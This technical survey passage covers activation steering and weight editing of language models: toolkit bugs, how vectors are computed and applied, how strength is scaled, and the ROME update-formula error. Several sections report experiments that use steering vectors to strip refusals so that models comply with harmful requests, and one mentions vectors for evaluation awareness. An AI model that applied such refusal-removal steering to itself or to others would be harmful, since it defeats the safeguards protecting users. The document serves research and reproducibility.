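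The log has no details of the centring error, so it may not have been the one in the example. For most of a year after the paper appeared in September 2024, the official code's default settings gave results further from the paper's than IBM could achieve. Anyone who failed to reproduce the paper in that time could reasonably have blamed the method. Because the default changed, the same user code could also give different vectors before and after August 2025.

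The problem in repeng matches the example more closely. In *Two bugs in repeng*, a developer writing as bamdad wanted a vector for a single concept, oceans. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans.", and the negative prompts used a list of unrelated words, so the differences varied only because the negative prompts did. repeng's pca_diff option subtracts the mean difference, which is the ocean concept, and returns the main direction of variation among the unrelated words.

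bamdad checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ignoring sign, the similarity between repeng's vector and the main direction of the negative prompts alone was 1.000 at every layer. Vectors from two halves of the data had similarities of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference.

This is one developer's report and covers only a fixed positive prompt, but subtracting the mean removes the average difference whatever the prompts are. pca_diff then depends on the pairs showing the behaviour to different degrees.

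The post's other bug affects repeatability. For large models, repeng's PCA routine uses a fast approximation that relies on random numbers, and repeng doesn't fix the seed, the starting value that determines those numbers. The same code and data therefore give a different vector on each run. bamdad found the difference hard to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Switching to the exact method takes one line of code.

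### Mean difference against PCA on real models

Im and Li compared four formulas on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, reading activations and steering at layer 13. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours and measured the average probability of the target answer. The mean difference worked best for all seven. For corrigibility, it reached 85.7%, compared with 79.5% for a linear probe, 64.3% for PCA on pair differences and 63.9% for PCA on all the activations. It also worked best when they subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviours.

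A plot of the corrigibility activations supports the explanation from the worked example. The positive and negative texts separated clearly along the mean difference and the probe's direction, but not along PCA's direction, which was almost perpendicular to the line between the two groups.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the formulas produce vectors of different lengths. Im and Li tried the same six multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, for every method. A PCA vector has length 1, so these multipliers could move an activation by at most 3, whereas the mean difference keeps its natural length. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) reports natural lengths of 2.4 to 5.9 in two 8-billion-parameter models. If Llama 2's vectors are similar, the mean difference could move activations several times as far as PCA at the same multiplier. The two kinds of PCA also scored within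 half a point of each other on every behaviour, which might mean that neither had much effect. A fairer test would give all the vectors the same length before choosing the multipliers.

EasySteer's results are more mixed. Xu and colleagues tested several methods on TruthfulQA. They computed the vectors from truthful and false answers to half of the questions, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They read activations at the final token for the mean difference, PCA and the probe. A language model judged the open-ended answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

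| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-1.5B, open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.08 | 27.17 | 50.55 | 43.45 |
| Mean difference (CAA) | 60.10 | 30.11 | 56.79 | 45.90 |
| PCA | 59.24 | 28.52 | 62.67 | 45.29 |
| Linear probe | 56.06 | 25.34 | 56.67 | 44.31 |
| Trained vector | 59.85 | 27.17 | 62.18 | 43.94 |
| LoReFT | 56.43 | 33.41 | 53.12 | 44.43 |

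PCA beat CAA by almost 6 points on Llama's multiple-choice questions, which conflicts with Im and Li's finding. The percentages match whole numbers of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so this lead is 48 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. On open-ended questions, where Llama has to write its own answers, PCA loses this advantage and CAA leads by five questions. CAA's lead on Qwen is only seven questions.

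No method is best in every case, and comparing methods on one measure can mislead. LoReFT, for example, gave Qwen the most correct open-ended answers but lowered its fluency score from 3.90 to 3.13, while CAA raised it slightly to 4.00.

The table also labels the method only "PCA", although EasySteer has two versions of PCA whose vectors can point in different directions. Someone repeating the experiment would have to find out which version Xu and colleagues ran, and the worked example shows that using the wrong version could matter more than the choice between PCA and CAA.

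### Which token to read

Every formula so far assumes one activation per text, but a model produces one for every token. AxBench averages the activations over all the tokens, while most implementations of CAA use the last token's activation.

For CAA's original multiple-choice pairs, averaging activations over all tokens instead of using only the last one hardly affects the vector's direction. The texts in a pair differ only in the final letter, and activations don't depend on later tokens, so the difference in activations is zero at every earlier token. Averaging over a 100-token question gives the same difference as using the last token, divided by 100. Each pair still contributes the same direction, but the vector becomes much shorter and short questions count for more than long ones.

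With longer answers, the position matters a lot. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered the models to mention topics such as cats or coffee, adopt a style, refuse requests or answer with nonsense. To get a vector for heavy use of emoji, for example, they could have the model read an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, the same text followed by an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. The table gives the average success rates.

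| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

In all three models, reading activations at the last token works better when the text stops before the answer, while averaging over tokens works better when the text includes the instruction, question and answer. With these full texts, the success rate on Llama 3.1 was 6.0% using the last token and 23.1% using averaging. Both methods did poorly when the text contained only the answer, and averaging was better only on Llama.

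These figures are averages over four or five vector formulas, so no single formula determines them. They are also the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so a user with fixed settings should expect lower scores.

Ye and colleagues think the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. An activation from the end of an emoji-filled answer reflects what the model has already written, which is less useful for making it write more emojis. To test this, they built texts that stop just before the behaviour. For the concept "dog", one ends with "Mornings feel easier when I see my". The best texts combined an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished sentence. Activations read at the last token of these texts beat the strongest conditions in the table on all three models.

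This is a difficulty for CAA, which reads activations at the answer letter, after the model has processed the answer. Bodin and colleagues compared two ways of reading activations on CAA's refusal data, which consist of 393 questions with two written answers each. They took activations either at the answer letter or averaged over the written answer, and computed the mean difference in both cases. They also steered with a random direction for comparison.

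All the vectors had length 1 before steering. Bodin and colleagues applied them at layer 16 at a range of strengths and tried to make the models comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. For each kind of request, they measured the share on which at least one strength changed the response as intended without turning it into gibberish. The score is the average of the two shares.

| Vector | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
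|---|---|---|
| CAA, at the answer letter | 0.168 | 0.033 |
| CAA, averaged over the answer | 0.459 | 0.089 |
| Random direction | 0.182 | 0.083 |

On Tülu, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the letter vector did no better than a random direction, and averaging nearly tripled the score. On Llama, averaging only raised the score to that of a random direction. Random directions score above zero because each request is tried at many strengths, and some attempts succeed by chance. With the letter vector, responses to about half the requests for each model broke down before any strength had the intended effect.

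The best vectors in the same experiment used the same mean-difference formula and scored 0.990 on Tülu and 0.960 on Llama. They were computed from activations at the last token before the response, using WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless requests with suitable responses. The scores agree with Ye and colleagues' result, but the comparison changes both the data and the token position, so it can't show how much the position contributed. Letter vectors can also work, since Panickssery and colleagues used them to change Llama 2's open-ended answers.

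"Last token" is ambiguous. Toolkits often process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones to equal length with meaningless tokens. Depending on the settings, the padding can come at the end, and code that takes the last position then reads padding. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had this problem when computing vectors for whether a model thinks it is being tested. Reading at a fixed position often returned a padding token or the end-of-text marker. The paper instead used code that found the bracket closing the answer choice, and adjusted the position for each model.

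For an answer written as "(A)", Panickssery and colleagues read the activations at the letter, while the other team read them one token later, at the closing bracket. Both could fairly describe this as the end of the answer, so anyone reproducing a vector needs to know the exact token and the padding rule.

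## How toolkits apply a steering vector: layer, position and strength

The formula *h* + α*v* doesn't specify the layer, the tokens or the value of α, and a vector can also be applied in ways other than addition. Toolkits set defaults for many of these choices, so two packages can apply the same vector under the name CAA and change the model by very different amounts.

### Four parts of a steering method

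In AI Steerability 360, Miehling and colleagues divide every activation-steering method into four parts:

- The estimator computes a vector from data.
- The selector picks where to intervene, such as a layer.
- The transform changes the activations there.
- The gate decides at each forward pass whether the transform runs.

The toolkit builds CAA and two other methods from these parts. ActAdd (activation addition) uses a single contrastive pair, like the "Love" and "Hate" example. Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Kenneth Li and colleagues published it in 2023 as a way to make models more truthful.

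| Part | ActAdd | CAA | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Difference for one pair, token by token | Mean difference over many pairs | A linear probe and a direction for every attention head |
| Selector | One layer | One layer | The heads with the most accurate probes |
| Transform | Add to the residual stream | Add to the residual stream | Add to each chosen head |
| Gate | Always open | Always open | Always open |

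ActAdd and CAA differ only in the estimator, but the estimator also affects where and when the toolkit can add the vector. ActAdd's estimator returns a separate vector for each token of the pair, and the toolkit adds these only in the first forward pass, when the model reads the prompt. CAA's average isn't tied to a position, so the toolkit can add it to any token in any pass. Miehling and colleagues still list ActAdd's gate as always open, even though the method stops steering after one pass, so the boundaries between a method's parts are a little arbitrary.

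EasyEdit2 splits steering between a generator, which computes vectors, and an applier, which does everything else. *SteeringSafety* splits it into generation, selection and application. Its selection block tries many layers and strengths on a validation set and returns the best combination, whereas in AI Steerability 360's CAA example the user sets the layer and strength by hand. A CAA score can therefore reflect an automatic search in one package and hand-picked settings in another.

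*SteeringSafety* also tests a gate taken from IBM's 2024 method for refusing selected kinds of request. The code compares the prompt's activations with a stored condition vector and steers only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. When the aim was to stop models refusing harmful requests, the gate greatly reduced side effects without making steering less effective. It did worse when the aim was to reduce bias, because the test prompts were too similar to the ordinary prompts used for calibration, and the code steered when it shouldn't have.

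### Adding, projecting out and clamping

A toolkit can set how much of a steering vector each activation contains, instead of adding the vector to it. If the steering vector *d* has length 1, the amount of *d* in an activation *h* is the dot product *h* · *d*. For example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers and *d* = (1, 0), so the first number tracks the behaviour. The table shows what happens to the activations (5, 2) and (1, 2).

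| Operation | New activation | (5, 2) becomes | (1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = −3 | *h* + α*d* | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Projecting out | *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d* | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Projecting out, then restoring a baseline of 1 | *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d* + 1*d* | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Clamping to 8 | *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d* + 8*d* | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |

Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, which can be too little to remove the behaviour from one activation and too much for another. Projecting the vector out removes an activation's whole component along it, so there is no strength to set. This leaves the component at zero, which may not be a normal value for the model, so affine concept editing (ACE) adds back the average component found in texts without the behaviour. Clamping sets the component to any chosen value. Researchers use it mainly on sparse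 autoencoder (SAE) features, where AxBench found that it performed worse on average than addition.

*SteeringSafety* builds five methods from these operations:

| Method | Vector | Operation | Tokens | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Mean difference | Project out | All | Input, attention output and MLP output of every layer |
| ACE | Mean difference | Project out and restore a baseline | All | Input of one layer |
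| CAA | Mean difference, from multiple-choice prompts | Add | After the instruction | Input of one layer |
| PCA | First principal component | Add | All | Input of one layer |
| LAT | PCA on differences between random pairs | Add | All | Chosen layer and earlier ones |

DIM, ACE and CAA all use the mean difference, and DIM and ACE compute it from the same prompts. Any gap between DIM and ACE must therefore come from how they apply the vector or from the layer the search picked. *SteeringSafety* scores each method by dividing its improvement on the target behaviour by its average unintended change elsewhere. For removing refusals, ACE scored 7.9 on Llama 3.1 8B and 9.7 on Qwen 2.5 7B, against 6.7 and 4.6 for DIM. On Gemma 2 2B, every DIM candidate exceeded the limit on side effects, while ACE passed and scored 6.0. CAA scored between 0 and 0.9 on the three models, but it also uses different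 prompts.

### One layer or many

A vector added to the residual stream at layer 10 is still largely present at layer 20, so the effects of vectors added at several layers accumulate. A projection is less lasting because later layers can add the removed direction back. This is presumably why DIM repeats the projection throughout the model.

This can distort a reported strength, as in *SteeringSafety*'s version of LAT, which considers every second layer from layer 8 on Llama 3.1 8B. If the search picks layer 12, LAT adds a vector at layers 8, 10 and 12, whereas PCA adds one at layer 12 alone. In one set of runs on explicit bias, the search chose layer 12 and a coefficient of 1 for both methods. LAT therefore added three vectors of length 1, so its total push could be up to three times as large as PCA's.

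There is little agreement on which layer is best. AxBench tested the mean difference at two layers in each of two models, and the earlier layer scored much higher in both. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 9B, the mean difference scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found the opposite when they searched over layers and strengths in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, steering worked best about 80% of the way up the layers. AxBench got the lower score at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, which is about 74% of the way up.

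The two teams measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Wu, Zhao and Chen checked whether adding a "Paris" vector made the model favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo as the next token. AxBench judged answers of up to 128 tokens. A vector added near the output affects the next token more directly but leaves fewer layers to work the concept into a sensible answer. Neither paper tests this explanation.

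Layer numbers can also differ by one between codebases. Most methods in *SteeringSafety* read and steer a layer's input, while *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) steers the output. The input of layer 24 is the output of layer 23, so a user who copies a vector and its layer number from one codebase to the other will apply it one layer too late or too early. The vector would probably still work, but the scores wouldn't match exactly.

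### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

A model usually processes the whole prompt in one forward pass and then runs once for each new token. These later passes reuse stored results from the prompt, called the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them. A toolkit can apply the steering vector to the prompt tokens, the generated tokens or both.

Steering only the prompt, as ActAdd does, still affects the answer because it alters cache entries that every later token can attend to. Steering only the generated tokens applies the vector again at each step and doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. This seems preferable when the aim is to change how the model answers rather than how it represents the question.

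Descriptions of where CAA adds its vector differ. Miehling and colleagues say that it adds the vector at all positions after the user's prompt, but their sample code sets the token scope to "all", which seems to include the prompt. *SteeringSafety* applies CAA at "post-instruction" tokens. These appear to be only the few formatting tokens that chat models place between the user's text and the reply, because the paper suggests that CAA's effect may weaken when the relevant computation extends beyond them, as in long answers. If so, this version is a much weaker intervention than the one Miehling and colleagues describe.

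Steering every generated token can make replies worse in long conversations. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With CAA, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetitive loops. It fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with their own method. They attribute the decline in the other steering methods to the cache, which carries steered activations from one turn to the next. They chose the settings using only the first turn, so a weaker setting might have worked for more turns.

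### The arithmetic of strength

The effect of a given strength α depends on the length (norm) of the vector it multiplies. Suppose the residual stream at some token has a length of 100 and the raw steering vector has a length of 8. A strength of 2 then adds a vector of length 16, which is 16% of the residual stream's length. If the toolkit first rescales the steering vector to length 1, the same strength adds only 2%, and the user would need a strength of 16 to get the original effect.

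Toolkits commonly either rescale steering vectors to length 1 or use them raw. *SteeringSafety* always rescales them, and AI Steerability 360 makes this optional. The length of a raw vector can be informative, because a mean difference is longer when the two groups of texts are farther apart. But it also means that the same strength α adds a larger vector for some behaviours than for others.

Neither convention takes account of the residual stream, whose norm varies between tokens, layers and models. At a token with a norm of 300, an added vector of length 16 is a push of only 5%. A toolkit can correct for this by making the strength relative:

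*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the norm of the activation and *v*/‖*v*‖ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. With α = 0.16, the toolkit adds a vector of length 16 to the first token and 48 to the second, which is 16% of the activation's norm in both cases. Xenos and colleagues use this rule because they argue that a single fixed strength would be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another, and wouldn't transfer between the three models they tested.

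### Corrected strengths in two 2026 papers

Wu, Zhao and Chen studied how the convention for setting steering strength can create a false result. In their first set-up, they added raw mean-difference vectors to the Qwen3 models at a fixed layer and strength, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect of steering grew steadily with model size, which looks like a finding about large models.

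The raw vector's norm ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's norm across models, with no clear relation to model size. The same strength therefore produced a change more than twice as large, relative to the residual stream, in some models as in others.

They then used relative strengths, chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, and measured the target concept against a control concept. Steering still worked in every model, but the trend with model size was no longer significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate trend remains possible.

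The false result appeared only with raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and a crude measure together. In a follow-up test that kept the better measure throughout, raw units at a fixed layer and strength gave no significant trend. Relative units didn't make up for a badly chosen setting. At a layer two-thirds of the way up and a strength equal to the full residual norm, the share of concepts that passed the test ranged from 25% to 88% across models.

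Aparin and Gaintseva question whether one number can describe strength. Adding a steering vector changes both the direction of an activation and its norm. For example, adding a vector of norm 100 to a perpendicular activation of the same norm turns the activation by 45 degrees and increases its norm to about 141. The same vector turns an activation with a larger norm less, so the effect varies from token to token. This matters most for Gemma, whose activation norms vary more than those of Llama and Qwen.

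Adding a steering vector can change both the direction and the norm of an activation. To separate these changes, one study compared six operations on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the operations keep the original norm, and some turn every activation to the same angle with the steering vector. In the same study, linear probes trained on only the direction of the activations did about as well as probes trained on the full activations, while probes trained on only the norm did little better than chance. This suggests that the direction encodes the concepts.

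A toolkit that restores the activation's original norm by default may damage fluency when users steer at high strength. The strongest setting tested turned every activation until its cosine similarity with the steering vector was 0.7. At that setting, making the activation 20% longer than the original gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) in every test. At high strengths, modest lengthening cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. The best value could be higher than 20%, since that was the largest increase tested.

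### AxBench and the trained vectors that scored 0.026

AxBench sets the strength in yet another way. For most methods the vector has length 1, and the code finds its maximum activation *m*, the largest dot product between the vector and any activation in a set of test texts. The strength is then

α = factor × *m*

so a factor of 1 adds as much of the concept as the strongest example naturally contains. Wu and colleagues try 14 factors for each concept and keep the best one. For SAE features they take *m* from Neuronpedia. Computing it from their own texts instead changed the average score only from 0.165 to 0.152, so the source of *m* seems to matter little there.

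The rule may have been much less suitable for trained vectors, which AxBench calls supervised steering vectors. These scored 0.026 out of 2, the lowest of all the methods, compared with 0.239 for the mean difference. The unit-length constraint can't directly explain this score, because Wu and colleagues exempted supervised steering vectors from it on the grounds that they are hard to use for steering under that constraint.

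Another explanation may be that the formulas scale the vector differently in training and testing. Training adds the vector with a strength of 1. Testing multiplies it by the factor and by *m*, which grows with the vector's length. If the vector has length *L*, and its unit-length version would have a maximum activation of 10, then *m* = 10*L* and a factor of 1 adds a vector of length 10*L* × *L*, or 10*L*². For a vector of length 5, this is 250, compared with 5 during training, so the factor would have to be 0.02 to match the training strength.

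These lengths are invented, and the explanation assumes that the code follows the paper's description, but other results support it. Wu and colleagues used the trained vectors to detect concepts in text, a task that doesn't depend on strength. The vectors scored 0.912, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they had clearly learned something about the concepts. The mean difference scored 0.942.

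Their own method, ReFT-r1, also trains a vector to produce the desired responses. It keeps the vector at length 1 and scales it by activations during training, as the test does, and it scored 0.543. ReFT-r1 also learns to detect the concept, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling. Even so, the score of 0.026 is only weak evidence that trained steering vectors don't work.

Scores for the mean difference can also shift a lot. Xenos and colleagues ran AxBench concepts on Gemma 2 9B with relative strengths, and the mean difference scored 0.48 at layer 21, compared with 0.322 at layer 20 in AxBench. Prompting scored about the same in both papers (1.03 and 1.075). The judge, concepts and answer length also differed, so the strength rule may explain only part of the gap.

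### Sweeps and search grids

No single strength works everywhere, so toolkits let users try several. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate this with PASTA, a method that rescales attention scores instead of adding a vector. The user marks part of the prompt, and PASTA makes the model attend more to that part. PASTA's strength is also called alpha, but its values aren't comparable with the α of a steering vector.

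One experiment tested PASTA on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using prompts that contain checkable instructions, such as writing at least 500 words without commas. PASTA emphasised the instructions at strengths of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 to make the model follow them more closely. The toolkit measured how well the model followed them and scored the quality of its responses with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. Strengths of about 10 to 15 gave the best results. At higher strengths, the responses got worse and the model followed fewer instructions.

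The same paper's example of a fixed comparison between PASTA and the unsteered model uses a strength of 5, which is below the best range. Anyone who used that example as a benchmark would probably underrate PASTA. The effect of steering vectors can peak in a similar way. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that it rose at low strengths, then declined as steering damaged the model's predictions.

*SteeringSafety* searches for the best layer and strength automatically. For each method, it tries every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, and for methods that add a vector, it also tries whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, that makes about nine layers and six non-zero strengths, or about 54 combinations. The code discards any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions (a KL divergence above 0.1), then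 keeps the remaining setting with the best validation score.

The grid of strengths may be too narrow. All the vectors have length 1, so a single addition can move an activation by at most 3. Some of the raw mean-difference vectors that Bodin and colleagues measured were longer than that, so even the strongest setting could be weaker than adding a raw vector once. The search often selected 3 or −3, which suggests that larger values might have worked better. DIM and ACE have no strength setting, so the limit doesn't affect them, which could explain part of their lead over CAA.

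A search can also pick a setting even when steering barely works. To reduce invented facts in Qwen 2.5 7B, *SteeringSafety* ran CAA with and without the limit on side effects. With the limit, the search chose layer 21 and a strength of 2, which scored 0.140 on 200 validation questions. Without it, the search chose layer 9 and a strength of −3, which scored 0.135. The two settings use opposite signs at distant layers, but their scores differ by only one question. Removing the limit only adds candidates, so the best score shouldn't have fallen. The scores probably vary that much between runs.

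### CAA in three codebases

These choices make it hard to compare AI Steerability 360's sycophancy example with the original CAA demonstration, or either of them with *SteeringSafety*.

| Setting | Original dessert example | AI Steerability 360 example | *SteeringSafety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 13 | 15 | Chosen by search |
| Tokens | After the prompt | "All" | After the instruction |
| Vector length | Raw | Raw or 1, depending on an option | 1 |
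| Strength | −2 | −10 | Chosen by search, from −3 to 3 |

The AI Steerability 360 example uses a strength of −10, five times the original −2, but how much further it moves activations depends on whether the toolkit rescales the vector to length 1. The sample code leaves that option at its default, which Miehling and colleagues don't specify. If the raw vector has a length of 4, for example, the original setting moves each activation by 8. The AI Steerability 360 example moves it by 40 if the toolkit keeps the raw length, or by 10 if it rescales the vector, in which case the two demonstrations are about equally strong.

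In the sample answer, the unsteered model agrees with the user and picks option A. The steered model responds that it is "just an AI assistant" without personal opinions, and picks neither option in the printed excerpt. This could be a less sycophantic answer, or a sign that strong steering has made the model evasive.

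## Editing toolkits and the ROME implementation error

A steering vector affects the model only while the code adds it, but an edit to the weights stays in the model. A mistake in editing code can therefore damage every later answer, even on unrelated subjects. The best-documented case is ROME, whose official code didn't match the formula in its paper. EasyEdit built on that code.

### How EasyEdit works

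Wang and colleagues divided EasyEdit into three main modules:

- The editor takes a prompt and a new answer from the user and puts them into the format the model needs.
- The method changes the model. Every method sits behind the same function, which receives the edit and returns the edited model.
- The evaluation module puts test questions to the model before and after the edit and computes the scores.

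In EasyEdit, a settings file specifies the model and the layers to change, and a trainer component prepares the extra network that some methods need. The user can have EasyEdit restore the original weights after each edit, so that each edit is tested separately, or make each new edit on top of the last one, which is called sequential editing.

For the edit that makes a model name Joe Biden as US president, the four main metrics are:

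- Reliability is accuracy on the edited prompt itself, such as "The president of the US is?"
- Generalisation is accuracy on rewordings, such as a prompt about the "leader" of the United States.
- Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. A model that completed "Larry Bird is a professional" with "basketball" should still do so.
- Portability is accuracy on questions that require reasoning from the new fact. Asked who is married to the US president, the model should now name Jill Biden.

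EasyEdit computes locality token by token. If an unrelated answer has three tokens and the edit changes one, the score is 66.67%. EasyEdit also records fluency, time and memory use.

Wang and colleagues ran eight methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using questions from a dataset called ZsRE. The scores are percentages.

| Method | How it edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
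|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | Fine-tunes one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |
| KN | Changes individual neurons | 28.95 | 28.43 | 65.43 | 37.18 |
| ROME | Rewrites one weight matrix | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| MEMIT | Extends ROME to many facts at once | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 |
| MEND | Trains a network to predict weight changes | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
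| SERAC | Sends relevant questions to a second model | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 57.82 |
| GRACE | Replaces activations with stored ones | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 |
| IKE | Puts the new fact in the prompt | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |

EasyEdit uses "editing" more broadly than usual, since it includes SERAC, GRACE and IKE, which don't change the model's own weights. GRACE gave the new answer to almost every edited prompt but almost none of the rewordings, so reliability alone isn't enough. No method did well on portability, which suggests the models had learned to give an answer without learning much about what follows from it.

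The methods also differ in speed. Ten edits to a 7-billion-parameter model took 6 seconds with MEND and 188 seconds with ROME, but MEND needs training beforehand. EasyEdit has since grown to list 19 methods for language models.

### ROME's update formula

ROME treats part of a transformer as a lookup table. The MLP in each layer has two weight matrices. For the prompt "The president of the United States is", the first matrix produces a vector, called the key, that represents the subject, "the United States". The second matrix turns the key into another vector, the value, which leads the model to its answer. To change the answer, ROME alters the second matrix so that the same key produces a new value. ROME edits a single layer, chosen with the causal tracing procedure that pyvene replicated.

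The update is:

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The symbols are:

- *W* is the second matrix before the edit, and *Ŵ* is the same matrix afterwards.
- *k* is the key for the subject.
- *v* is the new value (not a steering vector, as in earlier formulas). ROME finds it by adjusting a vector until the model answers "Joe Biden".
- *C* equals *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys for what the layer already stores. ROME computes it once in advance, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
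- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

*Wk* is the old value, so *v* − *Wk* is the change that the edit has to make. Multiplying the whole update by *k* makes the fraction cancel, which leaves *Ŵk* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*. The subject's key now produces exactly the new value. For any other key *j*, the output changes by (*v* − *Wk*) times the ratio

(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*j* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

This ratio is small when *j* has little in common with *k*, so most other facts should survive.

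The model's key for a subject depends on the text before the subject. To make an edit hold in different contexts, ROME puts various short texts in front of the prompt, such as "Therefore, I like." or "He is a.", and averages the resulting keys. Every *k* in the derivation is this average.

### Two keys in the released code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, set out to explain why ROME sometimes destroyed a model with a single edit. After such a "disabling edit", the model might repeat one word endlessly, fail at ordinary language tasks and resist further editing. They found nothing in ROME's mathematics to explain this, so they read the code. It computed

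*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v* − *Wb*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*b*)

where *b* is the key for the bare prompt, with nothing in front. The code had used *b* in two of the four places where the derivation has *k*.

The error was easy to miss because the faulty update still gives *Ŵb* = *v*, so the edit works perfectly on the bare prompt, where researchers usually test it. When the same key appears on both sides, the denominator (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* is a kind of squared length and is always positive. With two different keys, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Every other key that passes through the matrix then produces a badly wrong value.

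Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same error and measured the denominators. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that wrecked the model. The gaps were proportionally similar in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and Llama 2. The numerators differed much less between the two kinds of edits.

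They also found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of almost every harmful edit was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has unusual activations in these models, perhaps because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. The bare key *b* came from this position, whereas the keys averaged in *k* mostly came from later ones.

Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral did not show these failures because their tokenizers put a special start token before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed it, those models collapsed too, so the token had been hiding the error. Llama 2 was also harmed by a few other edits, whose subjects end in a full stop, and these remain unexplained.

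### How well the corrections worked

Yang and colleagues repeated the harmful edits with the averaged key *k* throughout. The table gives the highest perplexity they recorded (lower is better).

| Model | Before editing | After original ROME | After corrected ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

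The correction almost entirely prevented the damage. Since only the keys changed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapses.

Gupta and colleagues released two corrected versions of ROME. r-ROME uses the averaged key *k* everywhere, as in the original derivation, and p-ROME uses the bare key *b* everywhere. They made 5,000 edits to GPT-J with each version, using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. In one test they restored the model after each edit, and in the other they let the edits accumulate.

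The table's columns roughly correspond to reliability, generalisation and locality, but the scoring is less strict than EasyEdit's. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would generate something else. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Test on GPT-J | Version | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts | Overall |
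|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate edits | Original | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| Separate edits | r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| Separate edits | p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| Sequential edits | Original | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| Sequential edits | r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| Sequential edits | p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The error has little effect on scores when the model is restored after each edit, because harmful edits are too rare to change an average over thousands of edits. On GPT-2 XL, the original ROME implementation scored 89.35, slightly above r-ROME's 89.18. When edits are applied in sequence, however, a single harmful edit is enough to break the model for all the edits that follow. The original's sequential scores are not far above 50, the score a broken model would get by choosing between two answers at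 random.

The corrected versions still damage the model over long sequences of edits. r-ROME's score on neighbouring facts fell from 80.62 to 59.52, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's general abilities continue to decline.

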